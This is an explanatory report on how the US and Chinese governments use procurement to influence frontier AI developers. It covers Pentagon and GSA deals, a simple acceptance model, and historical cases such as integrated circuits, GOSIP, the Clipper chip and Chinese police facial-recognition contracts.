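# Government procurement as a lever over frontier AI developers in the United States and China

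## What does it mean for a government to steer AI developers by buying from them?

Government procurement is the purchase of goods, services and construction by public bodies. It has recently come to include general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and analyse documents. Frontier AI developers are companies that train such models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, though their ranking shifts often. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

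The procurement lever is the influence a government gains over suppliers by choosing what to buy, what conditions to attach, and which suppliers to exclude. Unlike a statute, which applies to every company within its scope, a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and a developer can decline to sign. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the current American approach to military AI as "regulation by contract". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, objects that agreements between an agency and a single vendor lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute.

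A subsidy also moves money from the state to a company, but the state gets no product in return. Informal pressure, such as a minister's phone call or a public rebuke, creates no obligation that a court would enforce. In practice these categories overlap. A rule that favours domestic bidders works much like a subsidy, and a threat to cancel contracts is informal pressure that relies on the government's position as a buyer. The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observes that the department's contract requirements can become de facto rules well outside military systems.

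### Five channels of influence

A purchase, or the refusal of one, can affect a developer in five ways.

- Payment gives a developer a reason to build what the state wants. In 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman.
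- Conditions of eligibility determine who may sell at all. FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services, opened a fast track for chatbots only to companies that guarantee data separation.
- Reputation with other customers can rise or fall with a government deal. After OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, a user boycott helped push Claude to first place in the App Store, as Tillipman recounts.
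- Exclusion can reach the supplier's partners. A supply chain risk designation, which the Pentagon applied to Anthropic that same month, lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.
- Privileged access to data or secret work is something few private customers can offer. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the American government's classified networks.

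Contract values measure little besides payment, and a developer may care far more about the other four. The App Store episode shows that reputation can weaken the government's influence as well as strengthen it.

### When does a developer accept a condition?

A simple model helps to keep these influences apart. Let R be the profit on the contract, S the other business that depends on government goodwill, and C the cost of complying, which may take the form of lost customers, departing staff, a worse product or a breach of principle. A developer accepts a condition when

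R + S > C.

A hypothetical company makes $2 million a year in profit from a government contract. Officials ask it to delete one prohibition from its usage policy. Management expects that some researchers would resign and some customers would leave, costing the company $30 million. If only the contract were at stake, the company would refuse, because the expected loss exceeds the contract's profit.

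Suppose instead that the same company earns $400 million a year from banks, cloud providers and manufacturers that also work for the government. It thinks that if it refuses, there is a 10 percent chance officials will drive all of those customers away. S is then $40 million, and the company accepts because the sum is $42 million against $30 million. Doubling the contract would not change the decision in either case, because R would rise only from $2 million to $4 million. Halving the perceived chance of retaliation would make the company refuse in the second case, because S would fall to $20 million and the sum to $22 million.

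So S depends partly on belief. A credible threat raises it, and a court ruling against the government can lower it, even if purchases stay the same. The government's dependence on a supplier also matters, since a threat to drop that supplier is less effective when the agency has no replacement ready.

The model needs some qualifications. For a company that treats a principle as non-negotiable, C has, in effect, no upper limit. R should include profit that the developer expects later, because otherwise the model can hardly explain why a company would sell to the government at a loss to become a supplier. And where an agency downloads an open-weight model and hires an integrator (a firm that installs and adapts another company's AI model for a customer), the developer may earn nothing and sign nothing, so the contract's conditions bind the integrator.

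A low C makes influence hard to measure for a different reason. FedRAMP's fast track also requires features such as single sign-on, which large private customers commonly want. A developer that adds them has met a government condition, but it would probably have added them anyway.

### How the United States buys

No single office buys AI for the American government, and an agency's leverage over a developer depends on how it buys. Agencies most often buy a model as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. As Washington Technology explains, Part 12 limits agencies to terms that are customary in the market. The vendor's usage policy is therefore the starting point, and an agency that wants wider rights needs the vendor's consent, which it often gets by paying more. Agencies that switch on an AI feature in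 software they already license have even less room to negotiate, because changing the AI terms means reopening the whole licence. Part 15 of the FAR allows an agency to negotiate tailored terms on usage, data and transparency, but the process is slow and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses mainly for prototypes, are contracts not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). They are also exempt from many of the usual requirements on solicitation, competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and losing bidders are less able to protest an award. As of December 2024, the statute covered certain prototype projects of up to $500 million and follow-on production of up to $100 million. Above those limits, Pentagon leaders had to determine in writing that the work was essential to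 critical national security objectives, and inform Congress.

The Pentagon used this form for its 2025 deals with the four AI developers. The two sides can agree to almost any terms, including broad usage rights for the agency and restrictions sought by the developer. But Tillipman points out that the statute governing disputes under ordinary federal contracts does not apply, so a developer has only the remedies it negotiated.

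The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The four AI ceilings total $800 million, less than a twentieth of the fiscal 2024 total. Part of the agreements' appeal may be that if the Pentagon awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeded, it can give the same company the production work without a new competition. A developer deciding whether to accept a condition in a prototype agreement must therefore also consider its chance at that larger order.

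Civilian agencies often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide deals that other agencies can use. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers. An agency that orders from the schedule accepts GSA's terms and has little authority to change them, so one negotiation can set conditions for many buyers. GSA has extended this approach with OneGov, a programme it launched in April 2025 to act as "one buyer" for federal technology, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

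The prices have been close to zero. Google charges $0.47 per agency for Gemini and has extended the offer to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. OpenAI charged $1 per agency until September 2026. Its replacement deal halves the price of usage and doesn't commit agencies to any spending, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. R is therefore tiny, and quite possibly negative after the developer pays for its computers. The developers presumably expect it to grow. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, a GSA official acknowledged that prices will "eventually increase". By then, federal staff will have built their routines around the products.

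The US government aims to act as "one buyer" but does not fully do so. In October 2026, GSA agreed to a 40 percent discount on Claude while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. A developer that loses goodwill at one agency may still have it at another, which makes S harder for the developer to estimate.

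FedRAMP adds a security check for cloud services. Its 2025 fast track for chatbots had five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- guaranteed data separation
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- a listing on the GSA schedule
- readiness for a streamlined authorization within two months

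None of them concerns how the model itself behaves, for instance whether it helps a user to write malicious code.

Authorization takes time and money. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on the fast track in August 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced authorization at the "Moderate" level the following April. xAI is seeking the more demanding "High" level, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. That requires more than 400 security controls and an outside assessment. The process could take a couple of years, according to an estimate in FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. FedRAMP has since introduced new classes from A to D, with C close to the old Moderate level. By November 2026, ChatGPT held a pilot certification in Class C and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B, while some Anthropic products had begun the process, according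 to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

### Ceilings and spending

Headlines about government AI deals usually give the contract ceiling, the most that an agency can spend under the contract. Spending may be far lower. The Army awarded Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. After technical problems, the Army cut the programme back, and GAO found that it had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, so it is a much better guide to R than a ceiling, though the Treasury may pay the money later and the supplier's profit is smaller still.

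Even the obligation records have gaps. The Pentagon makes about half of its prototype obligations through consortia, groups of companies that a management organisation runs on the government's behalf. Of the 2,431 relevant records GAO checked for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 395 listed the management organisation as the vendor instead of the member doing the work. The Pentagon also reported 48 standard production contracts as having grown out of prototype agreements, but only seven had. A developer whose model reaches an agency inside another company's platform may not appear in the federal record.

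### How China buys

China has two overlapping procurement regimes. The Government Procurement Law, which the Ministry of Finance oversees, covers government departments, public institutions and public organisations from the central government down to the counties. These bodies spend over RMB 3 trillion a year (more than $400 billion) on everything from buildings to software, according to Trivium China's *Legislature seeks input on Government Procurement Law* (2026).

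Article 9 of China's Government Procurement Law directs buyers to further the state's economic and social goals, and Article 10 requires them to buy domestic products unless none is available on reasonable terms or another exception applies (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Government Procurement Law (Chinese and English Text)*). Djaghe's *China's Legislature Takes Up Revisions of Government Procurement Laws* (2026) explains that in September 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy giving qualifying domestic products a 20 percent advantage when buyers compare prices. If a buyer applies this as a deduction, a domestic bid of RMB 1.2 million is compared as if it were RMB 960,000. Xinchuang, the programme to replace foreign hardware and software in government and state firms, adds to the pressure to buy domestic products.

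State-owned enterprises, the companies that central or local governments control, fall outside the Government Procurement Law. An earlier draft revision would have covered those that run public utilities and infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. For now, the Tendering and Bidding Law in practice governs their purchases, under a different ministry-level body, the National Development and Reform Commission. Its compulsory rules concern construction projects and the key equipment for them, according to the text in LexisNexis' *Tendering and Bidding Law of the People's Republic of China*. A state bank that wants a chatbot is therefore not clearly required to issue a tender (a public invitation to bid), but if it does, the law governs the process.

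China's legislature considered revisions to its bidding and government procurement laws in June 2026. The bidding draft would make buyers disclose the main reasons for choosing a winner in compulsory tenders, according to Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026). The procurement draft would forbid anyone from illegally blocking suppliers from a local market, which suggests that local governments favour local firms. Chinese developers sell to thousands of separate buyers, each with its own budget and local loyalties, and China has no equivalent of the OneGov negotiation. Beijing steers these buyers mostly by setting rules about what they may buy.

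Steering developers through procurement is difficult to observe in China because the state that buys AI also registers public chatbots before launch and controls many of the largest corporate customers. A developer could have strong reasons to please officials even if it never won a tender.

China's Government Procurement Law leaves the rules for military purchasing to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to Chambers' *Public Procurement 2024* (2024). The People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts its unclassified tenders on its own procurement website, separate from the Finance Ministry's portal for civilian buyers. A count of tenders on the civilian portal therefore leaves out military purchases, and even the PLA's site omits the secret ones.

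## When has government buying steered a technology before, and when has it failed?

In the 1960s the American armed forces and NASA helped turn the integrated circuit from a laboratory device into a mass product. Federal agencies later tried and failed to use their purchases to establish a networking standard and an encryption chip. Economists have estimated how police contracts in China changed what facial-recognition companies produced.

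### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958. He had no government funding, but he knew that the military wanted smaller electronics, according to *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics (Slomovic, 1988). The Army, Navy and Air Force were funding their own miniaturisation programmes at the time, and Kilby's device did not fit any of them.

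Two government programmes, Apollo and Minuteman II, drove the market for integrated circuits through 1964, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. IBM, the largest private customer of the big chipmakers, decided against using them in its 360 series computers. Designers of missiles and spacecraft cared more about weight and power consumption than about price. In 1962 NASA announced that its prototype Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile.

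The table below, calculated from Slomovic's figures, divides American shipments between the federal government and all other customers. The figures for government purchases from 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Sold to federal government ($ million) | Sold to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
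| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The early shares are uncertain. *Integrated Circuit Industry*, a 1965 article in the trade magazine Electronics World, put military sales at only about 65 percent of the 1964 market. Sales to NASA may explain part of the gap.

Prices fell quickly. Electronics World reported that many components cost more than $100 at first, but that by late 1965 an industrial customer could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because military parts had to meet stricter requirements than industrial ones.

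Government orders contributed to this in several ways. High prices for the first units justified investing in production, and large orders let manufacturers learn to make the circuits with fewer defects. Progress payments gave them cash before delivery. The military also wanted a second supplier for important parts, so companies shared production know-how with one another.

Military demand also affected which material the industry used. Early transistors were made of germanium. Silicon was harder to purify, but it worked over the wider range of temperatures that the military required. Slomovic identifies this requirement as a major source of demand for silicon devices. Production of silicon devices overtook germanium in 1966.

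It's harder to say whether integrated circuits would have failed without the government. Computer makers also stood to gain from smaller and more reliable parts, so they would probably have adopted the circuits eventually. Government purchases may mostly have sped up that adoption.

The government lost influence even as it bought more. Between 1964 and 1968, its purchases of integrated circuits roughly tripled, but other buyers' purchases grew from about $6 million to $197 million. Across all semiconductors, its share fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 12 percent in 1977, even though its spending doubled. Military orders had also become unattractive because chips had to withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers had to keep making the same part for as long as a weapon remained in service.

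In 1979 the Pentagon launched a programme for Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) to get back to the leading edge. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared that security rules would restrict what they could sell to other customers. Intel developed comparable chips with its own money. By then the commercial sales at risk were worth more than the military contract, so C had risen above R in the earlier model.

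### The networking mandate

In the 1980s two families of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, competed to connect the world's networks. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) came from the international standards body ISO, while TCP/IP, which the Internet runs on today, grew out of American research networks. Federal officials wanted compatible equipment. In September 1986, according to History of Computer Communications, representatives of 19 government organisations began work on a common purchasing specification called the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP).

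The government adopted GOSIP as a federal standard in February 1989, and from 15 August 1990 agencies had to specify it for all new networking products and major upgrades (*GOSIP Overview*). Many people expected it to work. *GOSIP*, an industry report from the period, predicted that the standard would force TCP/IP into retirement. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) describes how the engineers who maintained the Internet were also preparing to integrate OSI into it.

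The rule failed partly because it covered what agencies bought, not what they used. In *GOSIP & compliance*, a discussion among veterans of early networking, Carpenter (2022) quotes a history of the episode in which many network administrators resisted the policy and kept running TCP/IP, which the rule did not forbid. Another participant, Andy (2022), is sure that a plan written to satisfy the mandate "just went on a shelf". Andy was recalling this three decades later, but the remark fits the written history.

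TCP/IP also had a large head start, with proven products that federal agencies had already installed in great numbers. Crocker (2022), who managed a team that wrote networking software in the late 1980s, recalls developing OSI products "to the extent the standards allowed". Yet his company earned much of its TCP/IP revenue in Europe, where enthusiasm for OSI was greatest. A vendor could therefore offer an OSI product to qualify for federal sales while it made its money from TCP/IP. For such a vendor C was low, but the condition also had little effect.

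Tech Monitor reported that the Commerce Department eventually proposed to drop the requirement and let agencies choose their own protocols. By then the market had long since chosen, as the trade-press editorial *Out of step* (Route Fifty, 1996) complained.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls. Federal agencies would hold copies of the decryption keys and release them to law enforcement under a court order, an arrangement known as key escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic article on the policy's failure, explains that later devices would have extended key escrow to computer communications.

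The administration didn't make Clipper compulsory for private users. It hoped that federal purchases would create a market large enough to make the chip the usual choice, and the FBI bought about 9,000 telephone security devices to start that market. Export rules added another incentive, because companies could not get a licence to export strong encryption but would be allowed to export products with escrowed keys. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes this as a carrot next to the stick of arms control law.

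Hardly anyone else bought the chip. AT&T's TSD-3600 was the only telephone encryptor based on it, according to Crypto Museum. During the public comment period, the government received 300 letters opposing the standard and two supporting it, but adopted it anyway. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, published a major flaw in the design.

A better design would probably have failed too. People buy encryption to keep others from listening, and Clipper guaranteed that a third party could. Customers could also use strong encryption software such as PGP, which programmers had released to the public, and Walker (1994) testified that similar products were available from countries without comparable export controls. Foreign companies had little reason to choose a product whose keys the American government held. The government's purchase of nine thousand devices was too small to overcome these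 disadvantages. Export controls had a much larger effect. Blaze recounts that they had been enough to discourage companies from building strong encryption into their products at all. But export controls are regulation and do not depend on government buying.

### Facial recognition in China

The Chinese evidence is statistical. Two papers by overlapping groups of economists both use 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and the software those companies registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Public-security agencies, mostly police departments, awarded 28,023 contracts to companies on the list. A language-processing model classified the software's intended customer as government, commercial or unclear.

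Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether companies benefited from the data that came with police contracts. A company that analyses video for a city's police can train its algorithms on footage that no private company could collect on its own, then use what it has learned in a product for shops. The effect of the data is hard to isolate because better companies may win more contracts, and contracts also bring money and political connections.

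The authors therefore compared police contracts with each other. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture (a unit of government below the province) had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then estimated

y_it = Σ β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

where:

- y_it is the number of commercial products that company i had released by half-year t
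- T_it marks how many half-years separate t from the company's first police contract
- Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise
- α_t removes changes common to all companies, and γ_i removes permanent differences between them
- ε_it is the error term

β2 measures the growth in output after a data-scarce contract, and β1 the additional growth after a data-rich one. β1 is the estimate of interest, because companies in both groups had won police work.

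After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20.2 percent over the pre-contract level. They had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent. Output in the two groups had not been diverging before the contracts, which supports a causal reading. The results also held after excluding Beijing and Shanghai, or companies whose first contract came from their home province.

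Data was only part of the benefit. Companies with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 additional commercial products over the same three years, compared with about 7.7 for those with data-rich contracts, so the extra data accounts for roughly a quarter of the larger figure. The 5.8 is weaker evidence because it depends on when each company won its first contract, and companies may win contracts just as they are about to grow.

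*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines police contracts that followed local protests and other unrest. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, and the paper treats purchases that followed a quarter of above-median unrest as politically motivated. Two years after its first politically motivated contract, a company had released about 10 more products than expected (48.6 percent). About 3.5 of these were for government, 5.1 were commercial, and the rest had no clearly identified customer.

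Unrest might be more common in places where technology companies were already thriving. The study therefore used weather to predict when unrest would occur, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has little to do with a company's software plans. With predicted unrest in place of actual unrest, the increase was 9.3 products, of which 3.1 were for government and 3.7 were commercial. Winners of these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies that won other government contracts in the same conditions. The study found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

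One check gives weaker support. Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with other government contracts issued after unrest and found that the police contracts led to 9.8 more products. When they controlled for company size and contract value, the estimate fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that these controls remove part of the real effect, because money is one way a contract helps. When they used unrest predicted from weather, the corresponding estimate was 4.1 and remained significant.

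Both papers have other limits:

- Officials did not award contracts at random, and the statistical controls can miss reasons why a company won.
- Camera density is a stand-in for data. The authors did not observe which footage each company received or kept.
- The sorting model identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time.
- A count of registered products says little about quality, and the authors acknowledge that most were small advances.
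- The data covers one kind of AI, so it cannot show whether facial recognition drew engineers and investment away from other fields.

The results are nonetheless decent evidence that government buying can affect what companies develop as well as how much, since government software grew proportionally more than commercial software in the first paper. Neither paper measured whether police contracts made the products more secure or less prone to error.

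### When buying power works

The cases suggest three conditions under which purchases can steer a technology, though four cases cannot establish that all of them are necessary.

Government buying can steer a technology when the government accounts for a large share of demand. The US government bought almost every integrated circuit in 1963, and chipmakers built what it wanted. By the time of VHSIC, the Pentagon's chip program of the 1980s, it was a minor customer. The market for general-purpose AI models is more like the later chip market, because developers already sell to companies and consumers. The Chinese state may account for a larger share of demand than the US government does if state-owned enterprises count as government, which can be checked against revenue figures.

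**No better-paying market wants the opposite.** Computer makers and the Air Force both wanted small, reliable circuits, and shops could use the same face-matching algorithms as the police. Clipper's private customers wanted the opposite of what the government wanted. For AI models, whether other customers object depends on the condition the government sets. A ministry and a bank both want their documents kept confidential, but a demand to permit surveillance could drive away customers and staff. Developers can also adapt a model for one customer far more cheaply than a chipmaker can add a separate production line. A government-only version makes a condition easier to accept, but the condition may then have no effect on the product everyone else uses.

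**Government buying has steered a technology when the state supplied something that companies could not get elsewhere.** Early chipmakers needed a customer willing to pay very high prices for an unproven product, and Chinese facial-recognition companies needed police video. AI developers, by contrast, can raise money from private investors, and they train general-purpose models largely on text and code that they can collect or buy. Government data could matter more in specialised fields. Beraja and colleagues mention health records and satellite data, and classified military work is another field where government data has no private substitute.

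## What has the United States government bought from frontier developers?

The Pentagon has legally committed about $8 million under its four best-known AI agreements, according to federal records, although the agreements' ceilings total $800 million. The four companies holding those agreements also gave civilian agencies their first year of chatbots at prices of a dollar or less. Despite spending so little, the government has become a very large user of these products.

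### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model takes a series of steps with software tools instead of answering a single question. The work was to cover combat, intelligence and office systems. According to The Decoder, all four are two-year prototype other transaction agreements.

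OpenAI had won its award a month earlier. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million and expected the project to end in July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted that short schedule with other big technology contracts, whose announced totals are often spread over many years. OpenAI's agreement now looks much more like those contracts. By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended it to June 2027 and added one dollar, for a total commitment of $1,999,999, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a web page that reproduces federal contract data.

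The other awards are almost identical. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic, and its *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* lists the same amount for Google. HigherGov also gives that figure for a fourth award, which went to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). xAI presumably contracts through AIQ Phase, since the other three developers account for the remaining awards. The recorded commitments total 1 percent of the ceilings.

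The true figure may be higher. The records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they would miss any later commitment. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website, leaves out other transaction agreements, and that officials have moved the older contract database to a site that requires a login. Poulson also drew attention to a contract that most coverage had missed. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for a year of "AI platform training". That is 75 percent more than the money recorded for OpenAI under its $200 million award.

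The Pentagon also uses models through other companies' software. When it announced the four awards, CDAO said that staff could already use the latest models through platforms such as Ask Sage and the Maven Smart System. Poulson reports that Claude supported Maven, which the data company Palantir runs, during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Anthropic's $2 million in recorded commitments is therefore a poor guide to how much the military relied on Claude, though it is a reasonable guide to what the Pentagon paid the company directly.

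### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to its roughly 3 million staff. It handles sensitive but unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce, "I expect every member of the department to log in", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

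Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Growth then seemed to level off. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users in early July, and Fortune (2026) still reported 1.7 million at the start of September. Later that month, a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

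These figures are hard to compare because most don't specify a period. Someone who logged in once on Hegseth's instruction may count as a user. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes a surge in daily usage, but the number of prompts suggests that most people used the site only occasionally. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent about 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That is an average of about 44 each since the launch, or eight a month. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported that the site already had 1.1 million users in February. If each had sent one prompt a day, they would have passed 57 million in under two months.

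For almost nine months, Gemini was the only chatbot on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join, but the Pentagon didn't add it until 31 August, along with Grok. An official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, that the department wanted a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". The department had also planned to include Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic.

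With three chatbots on one site, users can switch by opening another one, which should make it easier for the Pentagon to drop a supplier. But the military version of ChatGPT lets staff build projects and custom assistants, and Grok's version stores reusable "playbooks" of a unit's know-how. Switching will become harder as staff build more of these.

### The classified networks

Until the end of February 2026, the Pentagon and other national security agencies used Claude, the first frontier model on classified networks, for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). As that relationship collapsed, the Pentagon signed up other companies:

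- OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported.
- xAI reached a deal in March, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.
- Google followed before the end of April.
- On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with those three (xAI by then belonged to SpaceX) and with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

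News reports therefore disagree on whether seven or eight companies signed. Some treat all the agreements as new, but OpenAI, SpaceX and Google already had theirs (Curry, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*).

The agreements let the companies deploy their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the classified levels of the Pentagon's scale for cloud security. The Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use", according to The Washington Times (2026). It has disclosed little else. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" and hadn't told Congress or the public how it used the tools.

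The eight agreements give the Pentagon fewer than eight interchangeable models, because Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres that host other companies' models. But the Pentagon has more alternatives than when it relied on Claude, so its threat to drop any one developer is more credible.

### Chatbots for a dollar

GSA signed up the same four developers for civilian agencies within two months through its OneGov programme. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency. Six days later, it offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. It then added Gemini at $0.47 per agency and, in September, Grok at $0.42. Perplexity, an AI search company, charges $0.25.

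By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. At $1 an order, the suppliers would have received about $120. The real total was probably higher, because OneGov sells other AI products and Claude's price may have been $1 per user, as Robles (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, rather than $1 per agency, as FedScoop reports. Either way, the revenue was tiny compared with what the suppliers would earn at normal prices. OpenAI reports more than a million users at all levels of government, and at its usual licence fee of $15 a month, a million users would bring in $180 million a year before any usage charges.

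The offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to expire on 30 September 2026. OpenAI switched to charging for tokens, the short pieces of text in which developers measure usage. According to GSA, the new agreement halves the token price, waives the licence fee and runs for 27 months from 1 October. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, then adopted a similar arrangement with a 40 percent discount until January 2029. Google's extended offer ends in February 2027, and the offers for Grok and Perplexity end in March 2027.

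Under the $1 deal, an agency could use ChatGPT ten times as much at no extra cost, but with token pricing its bill rises in proportion to usage. GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, warns that usage costs "can grow quickly" and advises agencies to set limits. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) GSA calls the new prices stable, but because they are set as a percentage discount, they would rise if OpenAI raised its standard token price, unless the agreement also caps them.

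GSA credits OneGov's AI agreements with about $1.6 billion in savings, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. This figure is a doubtful measure of what taxpayers gained. If GSA compares the discounts with list prices, the total includes money that agencies might never have spent, since few would have bought licences for millions of employees at full price.

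GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can evaluate different models. It charges a platform fee and passes on usage costs. An agency that has tested several models on its own work can more easily reject a poor renewal offer.

The national laboratories, which do scientific and nuclear weapons research for the Department of Energy, buy separately. Anthropic has deployed its models there, according to Goodwin. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) reported that Anthropic has a contract with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

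The table lists the main purchases. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Buyer | Supplier | Date | Ceiling or price | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (CDAO) | OpenAI | June 2025 | $200 million ceiling | $1,999,999 committed by March 2026 |
| Pentagon (CDAO) | Anthropic | July 2025 | $200 million ceiling | $1,999,998 committed by August 2025 |
| Pentagon (CDAO) | Google | July 2025 | $200 million ceiling | $1,999,998 recorded |
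| Pentagon (CDAO) | xAI (probably as AIQ Phase) | July 2025 | $200 million ceiling | $1,999,998 committed by August 2025 |
| US Cyber Command | OpenAI | October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million committed |
| Pentagon (GenAI.mil) | Google; later OpenAI and xAI | December 2025; August 2026 | – | – |
| Pentagon (classified networks) | OpenAI, xAI/SpaceX, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, Oracle | February to May 2026 | – | – |
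| GSA (OneGov) | OpenAI | August 2025 | $1 per agency; 50% off tokens from October 2026 | – |
| GSA (OneGov) | Anthropic | August 2025 | $1; 40% off tokens under the October 2026 deal | – |
| GSA (OneGov) | Google | August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | – |
| GSA (OneGov) | xAI | September 2025 | $0.42 per agency | – |

### Why sell for a dollar?

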